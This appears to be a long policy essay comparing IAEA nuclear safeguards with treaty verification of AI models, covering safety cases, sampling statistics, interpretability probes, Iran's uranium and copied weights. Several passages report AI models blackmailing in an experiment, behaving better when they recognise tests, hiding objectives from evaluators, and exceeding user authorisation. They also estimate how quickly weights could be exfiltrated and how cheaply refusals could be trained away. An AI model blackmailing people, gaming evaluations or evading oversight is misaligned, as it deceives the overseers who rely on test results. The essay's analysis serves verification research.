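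The AI company Anthropic, which published sketches of several safety cases in 2024, expected that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. It thought a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was probably infeasible. It wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally ending in a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

### Calls from scientists and from OpenAI

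Scientists on both sides of the US–Chinese rivalry have asked for safety cases. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Venice in September 2024, senior Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang, proposed that developers make a "high-confidence safety case" before deploying any model whose abilities exceed set thresholds. Independent auditors would check it, and states could require outside experts to approve it before any further training.

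Published copies of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) differ on what a safety case should contain. In the copy in the policy database AGORA, the standard is a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. In the version that Gardels printed for Noema magazine in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers should show a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable way. Either wording would cause problems in a treaty, because the AGORA text does not cover disagreement between Chinese and American scientists and the Noema text does not specify how low the probability must be.

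Under the IDAIS plan, developers would answer to their own governments, while an international body would oversee national rules and might eventually set methods for verifying them. This arrangement resembles Trager and colleagues' plan to certify states. The scientists also wanted automatic checks on whether the assumptions in a model's safety case still hold while the model is in use.

OpenAI took up the idea for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI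 as for aviation or nuclear power.

Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's internal process for reviewing the safety case for a training run. After the training team writes its case, someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in it, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI has to activate a plan for pausing every affected run.

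A treaty could borrow much of this, especially the dissent, which inspectors from a rival state would have a strong motive to write. But the guidelines cover reinforcement learning and not deployment, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks the list would be a big improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that OpenAI enumerates the risks it will address, which helps only if none are missing. The example's list of three escape routes has the same weakness.

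### Design information as the nearest IAEA practice

The IAEA already works with descriptions written by the inspected party, because states supply design information for each nuclear plant. Inspectors compare this information with the building, and analysts check it against other sources, such as news reports and satellite images. If the description shows two tanks and an inspector counts three, or a satellite image shows a building that the state left out, the IAEA can ask the state about that specific discrepancy.

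Inspectors could check much of the containment case the way the IAEA checks the plan of a plant, because a network diagram is either right or wrong about a particular connection. The developer would describe the test cluster, and inspectors would look for cables or servers missing from the diagram. Analysts could compare the description with equipment orders, research papers and reports from outsiders whose computers the model had contacted.

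The comparison fails for descriptions of the model itself. Anyone with an accurate plan of a plant can work out what the plant can do, because engineers decide where its pipes go. But developers can accurately describe a model's architecture and training without being able to predict how it will answer a particular request.

The IAEA's experience can help decide when a treaty should require a safety case. States once had until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new plant to send the IAEA its design information. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the Board of Governors asked for this information as soon as a government decides to build. Feakins and colleagues want a similar change in AI. In older industries, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired, but most proposals for AI concern a finished model that is about to be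 deployed. They point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not because test flights ended without a crash. A treaty that required a safety case only at deployment would give inspectors test results but little information about how the model was designed.

### What an inspector could run again

For the containment case, inspectors could repeat the network scan and replay the recorded attacks against the same version of the sandbox. They could also read a random sample of the model's transcripts. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should store these transcripts so that nobody can alter them. Inspectors could also simulate an escape and time the response. Under the same guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, which is easy to test.

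A rerun cannot show that six weeks of attacks were enough, that the attackers were as good as the model, or that there are only three ways out. Reviewers have to judge these points, and they will often disagree. The judgements get harder with more dangerous models. Buhl, Sett and colleagues wrote in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of future systems, and that regulators would have to build the capacity to review safety cases.

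OpenAI has begun letting outsiders examine some of this evidence. On 16 November 2026 it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

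Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Inspectors could check much of the claim about internal use by searching the logs. The claim about detectable reasoning is much harder to check because it covers attempts that nobody has seen.

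OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. That may be enough between a company and an assessor it has invited in, but a rival government would probably suspect that the most important evidence had been removed. A treaty would therefore need something like the jointly trusted data centre, where both sides' programs can use the evidence without people reading it.

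### Three million trials without a failure

Many of the claims in a safety case will depend on tests of the model's behaviour. Suppose a treaty allows a model to fail at most once in a million uses. If the true rate is exactly one in a million, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − 0.000001)^n. For 95% confidence that the rate is lower, evaluators need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

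n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3 million

Three million trials support the claim only if the model passes all of them. If it fails once, supporting the same claim takes about 4.7 million trials, and if it fails twice, about 6.3 million.

The time needed to run three million trials depends on the task. If a chatbot takes ten seconds to answer a question, a thousand copies could finish in a little over eight hours. If each trial is a four-hour job for an AI agent, the same number of copies would need 500 days, but developers replace their models within weeks. Somebody also has to mark the results. A marking program that misses half of all failures doubles the number of trials needed. If it wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, people have to read 3,000 flagged answers.

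A limit of one failure per million uses is also not very strict. A model that people use ten million times a day would still fail about ten times a day, which might be tolerable for rude answers but not for working instructions for a nerve agent.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and reflect real use. Running 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each produces three million results, but they mostly show how the model handles those 1,000 prompts. Real use is even harder to reproduce, because nobody knows in advance what users will ask. A model might, for example, fail half the time when a request has a certain odd phrasing, and only then. If that phrasing appears in one in ten million of the evaluators' requests, they have an 86% chance of seeing no failure in three million trials. Once people learn the phrasing and use it in one request in a thousand, the model will fail once in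 every 2,000 uses, 500 times the limit.

Inspectors at a plutonium store do not face this problem. If opening 44 of the 100 containers in the earlier example does not reassure them, they can open the rest, whereas evaluators can never test every prompt. Opening a container also does not change what is in it, but a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

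A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes the trials a poor sample of real use. Some of the evidence for this comes from Lynch and colleagues (2025), who gave models control of email at invented companies and put the models' goals in conflict with the companies' goals. Some models turned to blackmail. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, did so in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. The runs may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that the belief caused the difference, but the pattern should worry inspectors.

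If a model can recognise tests, evaluators can need far more trials to detect misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 real uses, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in them. Evaluators will see an average of one failure in 100,000 trials. They would need about 300,000 trials, instead of 3,000, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials will reveal the misbehaviour.

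Under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block a run. The guidelines also keep automatic graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its thinking. Written reasoning is one of the main ways to catch a model that recognises a test, and a model that noticed without writing it down would not be counted.

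According to InfoCom, OpenAI has also found that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, and it wants the criteria for crossing the first capability threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model. An inspectorate could usefully compare a model's behaviour in tests with its logs from ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test. Because the logs are private, this comparison would also belong in the jointly trusted data centre.

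### The gap between tests and the claims governments want

In a May 2026 position paper, Seth and Sankarapu argue that even well-designed behavioural tests cannot establish some of the properties that governments now ask about. Their inventory of 21 governance instruments includes laws, voluntary company policies and a California bill that the governor vetoed. For each instrument, they estimated how much access to a model the accepted evidence assumes, on a five-step scale from watching the model's outputs to full inspection and beyond. They compared this with the access that outside evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, and called the difference the "audit gap".

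None of the seven instruments discussed in detail gave evaluators enough access to assess every claim. Singapore's testing scheme came closest. California's frontier AI law, SB-53, did worst. It kept the claims about catastrophic risk from an earlier, vetoed bill but dropped the requirement that a third party assess safety.

The ratings are fairly rough. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal texts, and they acknowledge that the ratings depend partly on their view of what evaluators should be able to obtain. Their central argument, that a model hiding an objective produces the same test record as a model with no hidden objective, does not depend on the ratings.

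The remedy has a legal part and a technical part. Laws should state what behavioural tests can and cannot establish, and should hold claims about hidden properties to a different standard from claims about measurable ones. Evaluators should also get to examine the inside of the model. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot with three kinds of evidence:

- A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts, for example, whether a request concerns bioweapons.
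- An activation-patching test, in which researchers alter parts of that activity to find out which parts make the model refuse.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training, to check that the training produced the behaviour.

The evaluator would repeat all three inside secure hardware that keeps the weights sealed, with pass marks fixed beforehand and a limited computing budget, such as one day on one H100 chip. It would publish the outcome even if the repetition failed. That is close to what a treaty inspector would need. Secure hardware can currently handle this work on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but Seth and Sankarapu regard the full set of tests on models above 405 billion as aspirational.

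Probes have done well in experiments. In one that Seth and Sankarapu cite, they caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if deception is rare, most alarms will be false. Among a million answers, 100 of them deceptive, such a probe would flag at least 95 deceptive answers and about 10,000 honest ones. Developers might also train a model to satisfy the probe without changing its behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu consider this kind of false comfort the strongest objection to their plan. If the pilot fails, they want governments to demand narrower claims.

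OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 have since given evaluators more access than the paper assumed. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models' internals during training. It is too early to say whether this will close any of the gap, because the evaluators have yet to report and OpenAI gave them access voluntarily.

### Safety cases as industrial policy

Dong Ting, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have quietly become tools of industrial policy. Dong says they are used to shield chosen firms, control access to markets and make export controls sound respectable. The main example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company at first released only to select institutions in April 2026. Dong objects that American institutions wrote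 most of the standards used to judge American products, and that outsiders cannot tell who did the assessments.

The example shows selective access more clearly than it shows misuse of safety cases, since a company with a dangerous model has good reasons to release it slowly. But safety cases could still be misused under a treaty. The IDAIS scientists suggested making market access conditional on meeting global safety standards, and whichever government shaped those standards could use them against foreign competitors. Reviewers could reject a rival's safety case on the grounds that the attackers who tested it were not skilled enough, and nobody could prove that the reviewers' motive was commercial.

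Dong thinks AI verification can begin without trust, as Cold War arms control did. Scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere would agree on which abilities to test and what evidence to require. Third parties would run tests that others can repeat. Tamper-evident records would show which model ran and what it did, and cryptography could confirm this without revealing the weights. Dong rejects one-off certification in favor of continuous, independent and jointly designed checks, because developers update models quickly and models may act differently when they detect a test.

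This is close to what OpenAI and the IDAIS scientists say they want, which is encouraging, but the agreement is mostly about procedure. Dong expects governments to keep arguing about where to draw red lines and where test data should come from. Which models pass depends on how those questions are settled.

### Accepting safety cases anyway

For a deployed language model, the realistic alternatives to a safety case are a ban and a bare test score. A safety case states the assumptions that a bare score hides, so inspectors can challenge them. If the containment case assumes that the network diagram shows every device, one unlisted server would refute the case. A treaty could then allow the certificate to be suspended at once, without proof of bad faith. OpenAI's rule about pausing affected runs shows that a company can accept this in principle.

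Testing can also lead a developer to withhold a model. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, in tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. The company was judging its own product, so the case is weak evidence of how a government would treat a national champion. But it does show that a model can fail behavioural tests badly enough to stop its release, and a treaty would gain something from catching such models even if it missed those that hide their faults.

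Safety cases can still become what engineers call "paper safety", where a company writes the document to confirm a decision it has already made. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for AI on similar grounds, and thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They also warn against turning accepted arguments into fixed standards, because regulators introduced safety cases to let operators argue from their own circumstances. Treaty negotiators will still want fixed standards, because a rival can easily exploit a rule that adapts to each case.

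A sensible compromise would specify which claims a safety case must support, but not how to argue for them. As with proofs, governments could begin with narrow claims that tests and inspections can support well, such as that a model cannot reach the internet from its test cluster. Seth and Sankarapu accept safety cases for claims of this kind. A claim that a model has no hidden objectives should not be certified on present evidence, even if the safety case is long.

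The treaty would also need a rule for safety cases on which competent reviewers disagree. If disagreement blocks deployment, each government has a veto over the other's products and an incentive to invent doubts. If it does not, a government can approve any case that its own reviewers support. The governments would need this rule less often if safety cases made narrower claims and both sides could rerun more of the evidence.

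## Iran since June 2025 and the problem of copies

A proof or a safety case applies to one model, so inspectors who rely on a certificate have to keep track of that model. The IAEA lost track of Iran's most dangerous nuclear material in June 2025, and at the end of November 2026 it still did not know how much was left or where all of it was. Inspectors could still find the uranium, measure it and compare the total with their records, but they could not do the same for a model whose weights may have left their site.

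### The stockpile and the strikes

On 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing its nuclear facilities, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. The estimate comes from the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a November report to the agency's Board. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the IAEA estimated the rest from earlier information, including the plants' operating records. If all of it was at 60%, the uranium-235 in it came to

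440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg

This is about 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each, though Iran would have to enrich the uranium to about 90% to reach weapons grade. Iran also had 6,024.4 kg enriched up to 5%. That stock contains slightly more uranium-235, about 301 kg, but makes up only about four significant quantities, because a significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235 when the uranium is enriched below 20%.

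The 60% stock is small enough to move easily. As uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges use, it would weigh about 650 kg and fill roughly 130 litres as a solid, not counting its containers.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, mainly because Iran had never explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit. The IAEA cancelled the visit when the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026).

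The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the Israeli attacks continued until 24 June. Together, the attacks affected seven declared facilities that held nuclear material, including all three enrichment plants then operating. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

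### From Cairo to the Security Council

In Cairo on 9 September 2025, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement to restart inspections. The IAEA would continue to give notice of visits to the 13 undamaged facilities, and Iran would report on the damaged ones and their material "at the earliest possible time". Technical staff would review the procedures for each plant, but the safeguards agreement would not change.

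The UN sanctions returned later that month. The news agency JNS reported that on 20 October Ali Larijani, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran had cancelled the arrangement. In November the IAEA said it had received no official notice of the cancellation. Some inspections went ahead that autumn. The IAEA's November report lists seven inspections at four undamaged facilities in Tehran, in addition to the Bushehr power plant, which press reports often name as the only site inspectors have visited since the strikes. The inspectors did not get into any of the damaged plants.

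In February 2026 the agency could give no information on the current size, composition or location of the stockpile, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Their attacks killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit nuclear facilities. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. In November, Bushehr was still the only plant inspectors could visit.

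On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that this was the first referral of Iran in 20 years. After the previous one, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers similar action unlikely now because Russia and China can veto it. In October both countries also voted against putting Iran on the Council's agenda, but the motion passed with 11 votes because vetoes don't apply to procedural votes.

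In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA again could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared nuclear material. It asked Iran to consider gradual, technical steps that would let inspectors return. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's Board that no technical obstacle prevented the inspectors' return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Ten days later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, answered that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

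### Inspections and targeting

Iran gives several reasons for refusing. Its ambassador to the IAEA said in September that the strikes had made safe access to the damaged plants "materially impossible". Iran also has a legal grievance, because resolutions of the IAEA's General Conference describe an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities as a violation of international law. Grossi reminded the Board of these resolutions on the first day of the bombing and said that nobody should ever attack such facilities, but he called for restraint on all sides. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that the law suspending cooperation cited the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

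Iran also claims that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. In November it told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the US president was threatening further strikes on its nuclear facilities. It complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and demanded that the agency keep what it learns confidential. According to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, a Savage Minds newsletter article that largely takes Tehran's side, Iran regards the pressure for inspections during the war as an attempt to gather intelligence for more attacks. Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, but this is unproven.

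Iran's fear that inspectors' information will reach its attackers is reasonable even if Grossi has passed on nothing. Inspectors need the uranium's exact location to restore their records, and an attacker would need the same information to bomb it. The United States, which has bombed Iran twice, sits on the Board that receives the agency's reports. Those reports are confidential, but the Associated Press saw the November report on the day the IAEA circulated it.

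The case against Iran is also strong. The IAEA holds that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The agency showed in the Cairo arrangement that it would adapt its procedures to Iran's concerns. Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT to have produced such a stock of highly enriched uranium, and it has not filed the written report on the damaged plants that its agreement requires. Such a report could also help an attacker, but Iran has withheld information about undamaged facilities too.

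A state hiding uranium for a bomb and a state that only fears another air raid could both refuse, so Iran's refusal does not reveal its motive. Libnanews (2026) points out that the IAEA's inability to rule out diversion is not evidence that diversion happened.

An AI agreement could face the same conflict, because a register of data centres is also a list of targets. The addresses of the largest sites would reveal little, since satellites can already find them. Details of the power supply or the monitoring equipment would help a saboteur much more. After the strikes, Grossi and Araghchi had to negotiate the procedures for resuming inspections while tensions were high. The drafters of an AI agreement could settle in advance what an attacked party must report, how soon, and which details the inspectorate would keep from other governments.

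### Finding, measuring and reconciling the uranium

Until June 2025 the IAEA had an unbroken record of Iran's enriched uranium, which it calls continuity of knowledge, so it could update its total by adding what the plants produced and subtracting what they used. The agency's standard is to check highly enriched uranium every month, so by mid-November 2026 it was 17 checks behind. During that time Iran could have moved the containers, opened them or enriched their contents further. The 440.9 kg figure may therefore be out of date, and inspectors can use it only as a starting point for a search.

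Restoring the record would take four steps:

1. Iran reports what it has, where it is and what the strikes destroyed.
2. Inspectors find the containers. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium remains at one site.
3. They weigh the containers, measure the enrichment from the gamma rays that the uranium gives off, and send samples to a laboratory.
4. They compare the total with the 264.5 kg of uranium-235 that Iran had in June 2025. Further enrichment would change the amount of 60% uranium, but not the total amount of uranium-235 in the product and the waste.

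Suppose the inspectors found half the stock, 220 kg, in intact containers and Iran said the other half was under rubble. The IAEA expects a typical error of 25% when it measures material in a waste store. If it could do no better with rubble, the error on 220 kg would be 55 kg of uranium, containing 33 kg of uranium-235. That is more than one significant quantity, so the inspectors might never be able to rule out a small diversion. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) describes the task as long and difficult. Inspectors can still make progress, because every kilogram they find reduces the amount that could be elsewhere.

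A worse gap in Iran dates from June 2022, when Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that monitored its nuclear work under the 2015 deal. As a result, the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge about several things, including how many centrifuges Iran had made, and says it will not be possible to restore that continuity (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors can count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but they do not know how many its workshops made without monitoring. Inspectors would have the same difficulty counting copies of a model's weights, which are far easier to make than centrifuges.

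### Brundage's warning about an IAEA for AI

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* while the first bombing was under way. He favours an international agency with access to the largest data centres and a reputation for sticking to the facts. Its inspectors would check that chips do not go missing and that nobody carries model weights out on a thumb drive. They would also audit the largest systems against agreed safety and security standards.

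He thinks this could work because almost nobody wants AI to escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons. He also expects the computing supply chain to be easier to monitor than the nuclear one, since there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers.

Brundage warns that the IAEA largely had both access and credibility in Iran, and Iran was bombed anyway. Governments broadly agreed on the agency's main findings, but it could not tell them what to do about a state that did not want to follow the rules. An AI agency would have a similar limit, especially if its members could agree only on rules against the worst dangers. Brundage thinks the 2015 nuclear deal might have prevented the crisis if it had survived, but it would have done so through more than inspection.

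He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can detect large-scale enrichment much more easily than a decision to build a weapon, and in June 2025 the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had made that decision. For AI, he expects it to be feasible to track the ten largest data centres, much harder to track the top hundred, and very hard to notice that a company has switched off a safety feature that was slowing its work.

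The time available to respond could also be much shorter with AI. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he does not claim to know. He suggests that trusted AI auditors might help human inspectors keep up.

Events since then have mostly strengthened his argument. Before the strikes, inspectors had verified more than 98% of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%. Afterwards they could verify none of it, so inspections had failed to prevent a conflict that then ended them. But the earlier inspections still have some value, because without the June 2025 figure nobody would know how much uranium to look for. Iran is also an extreme case among the roughly 190 states under safeguards, and a poor guide to how inspections work when sites are not under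 attack.

### Copies that leave the original in place

A theft of model weights could be over within minutes. A 10-gigabit-per-second line can send the one-terabyte file of a trillion-parameter model in a little over 13 minutes.

If the device that records a data centre's outgoing traffic failed for an hour, the line could carry four complete copies of a model in that time. Inspectors could then return to find every chip in place and the model's cryptographic fingerprint matching the one on its certificate. These checks would confirm that the original was there, but not whether anyone had copied it.

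The steps that could restore the Iranian record would not help inspectors account for copies of an AI model. Searching for a copy could mean examining every storage device in the world. Measuring the original would not show whether it had been copied, because copying leaves it unchanged. Inspectors would also have no total to reconcile, since any number of copies could exist without affecting what is in the data centre. No later inspection can prove that no copy exists, though a whistleblower or a spy could prove that one does.

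The inspectors would therefore have to prevent a gap, or make sure that a short one does little harm. They could limit the harm by giving the data centre a slow connection to the outside world. A chatbot service that sends out a million words a second needs only about 50 megabits per second. At that speed, copying one terabyte of weights would take almost two days, so a thief could take only about 2% of them during the hour-long failure. The slow connection would give the inspectors time to repair a camera or a recorder, but it would not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and it would inconvenience developers who regularly move models between sites.

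The agreement would also need a different rule from the one the Board applied to Iran. The Board can refer a state if the IAEA is unable to verify that nothing has been diverted, and the state can remedy this by letting inspectors in. Even an honest developer with a gap in its records could never prove that no copy existed. If the agreement required that proof to end the breach, one broken recorder would put the developer in breach permanently. It would be fairer to penalise the failure to keep the record and to require stronger protection at that site from then on.

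Anyone who has a copy can also alter it. Retraining a trillion-parameter model on ten million words or word fragments, for example to stop it refusing dangerous requests, takes roughly 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft agreement would require a report. Sixteen H100 chips could do that in about three hours at 35% of their top speed, if the model fits in their memory. The altered copy would have a different fingerprint, so the original certificate would no longer apply to it.

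### Published weights

Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so nobody has to steal them. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, released MiMo-V2.6-Pro this way in September 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026). Xiaomi claimed that the model scored higher than its leading open-weight rivals, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, on a widely used index of AI ability.

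Such a model is the easiest kind to inspect. Its weights are not secret, so Chinese and American officials could rerun a proof or a safety test on their own computers, without needing a data centre that both sides trust. Independent researchers could check the certificate for mistakes. Supporters of open models can fairly say that such checks are better evidence than a company's private test results.

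But anyone can remove the refusals, monitoring and gatekeeper from a published model. To certify one, the developer would have to argue that it remains safe even after determined people have retrained it and connected it to other software. Evaluators could test this by trying to retrain it themselves. For a narrow danger such as nerve agents, they might find that even the retrained model doesn't know enough chemistry to be useful. But they could not test methods that nobody has invented yet, and users could supply the missing knowledge later.

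A mistake in certifying a published model would also be permanent. If evaluators find a dangerous flaw in a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off the same day. Withdrawing a published model's certificate would leave every downloaded copy working. A verified-AI requirement should therefore treat publishing the weights as the most demanding kind of deployment and require the evidence before release. It could do little about weights already published.

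### Large-scale use, sales and liability

A verified-AI requirement could ensure that large services run certified models, but not that every copy of a model is certified. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model fits on 13 of them, which would cost about $390,000 at $30,000 each. MIRI's draft requires a group of chips to be in a declared facility only if it has more than 16, so a criminal group or a small company could run one copy without declaring anything. Serving millions of people takes thousands of chips, and inspectors could check which model is running at sites of that size if trusted hardware reported the model's fingerprint.

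Regulators could also police commercial releases, because a company that sells access to a model has customers, bank accounts and an address. They could require a certificate before a product goes on sale, and cloud providers and public agencies could refuse to deal with sellers who have none. Regulators could also buy access like any other customer and check that the service behaves like the certified model, though a modified copy might differ only on questions they did not ask. These measures would not cover free downloads or models that a company uses only for its own work.

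Liability could cover some smaller users. A law could make whoever runs an uncertified model pay for the harm it causes, without the victim having to prove carelessness. It could also make a developer share the cost if poor security let the weights leak. Insurers would have a reason to ask companies which model they use. But a victim would have to show that a particular model caused the harm, which is difficult if its operator kept no records. Holding developers responsible for what strangers do with published weights would also discourage many from publishing, including those whose models are harmless. The threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter a terrorist group or a foreign intelligence service.

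## Certifying models that are replaced every few weeks

A company that ran only certified models would still need new certificates all the time, because developers replace their models so often. Anthropic launched models on 13 dates between February and November 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Safety document | Days since previous launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | System card | – |
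| 17 February | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | System card | 12 |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | System card, without a general release | 49 |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | System card | 9 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | System card | 42 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | System card | 12 |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | System card | 21 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | System card | 24 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Joint system card | 39 |
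| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | System card | 21 |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | System card | 6 |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | System card | 9 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | System card | 33 |

Some of these dates come from launch announcements, such as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026). Most of the others are inferred from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, which lists the earliest date the company may retire each model. Where an announcement gives the launch date, the earliest retirement date is exactly a year later. The column on safety documents relies partly on a general statement in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the company publishes a system card with every release. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months.

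Anthropic launched a model every 23 days on average, and customers who always used the latest Opus model had to switch every six to ten weeks. A system card contains the company's own judgement of the risks, so it is less demanding to produce than a safety case that outsiders must accept. Even so, the card for Mythos Preview runs to 244 pages, according to *Overview*, a reader's online guide to it.

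New models also do not replace old ones straight away. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic listed 16 active models, which used 13 different sets of weights. An inspectorate would have to monitor all 13 while it assessed the next model.

Anthropic may now release models more slowly. On 30 November the company said it had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the initial training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its competitors have not announced anything similar. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) counts eight launches by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba in the ten days from 9 to 18 November.

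### Yearly checks on plants that last for decades

The IAEA works on a much slower schedule than AI developers. Rokkasho had still not opened about 26 years after the agency began planning for it. Operators take a physical inventory once a year, and the agency publishes its conclusions for each year the following year. An AI inspectorate on the same schedule would report on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2027, when Anthropic may already have retired it. Claude Opus 4.1 was in service for exactly a year, until August 2026.

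The IAEA's rule that states must report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it would suit AI better. The rule, modified Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, works only if the state applies it. Iran accepted it in 2003 and stopped applying it in 2007, though the IAEA holds that a state cannot suspend it unilaterally. Iran did not tell the agency about its new enrichment plant at Isfahan until June 2025.

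AI developers could give early notice, since they plan large training runs well ahead. Anthropic had scheduled its next run for November and could tell the public that it would now start in January. If a treaty required notice when a company decided to train a large model, inspectors would have months to settle which tests it must pass. If they heard only when the model was ready, they would have to delay the launch or rush their work.

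The IAEA also has rules for plants that change. Under its 1968 safeguards rules, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the agency reviews a plant's design again before a state makes a "significant modification" to it. States must also report some transfers of material within two weeks if the transfers significantly change the amount in a plant, and each state agrees with the agency beforehand on what counts as significant. They can set that threshold in kilograms for plutonium, but for an AI system they would have to decide which kinds of change matter.

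### Changes that invalidate a certificate
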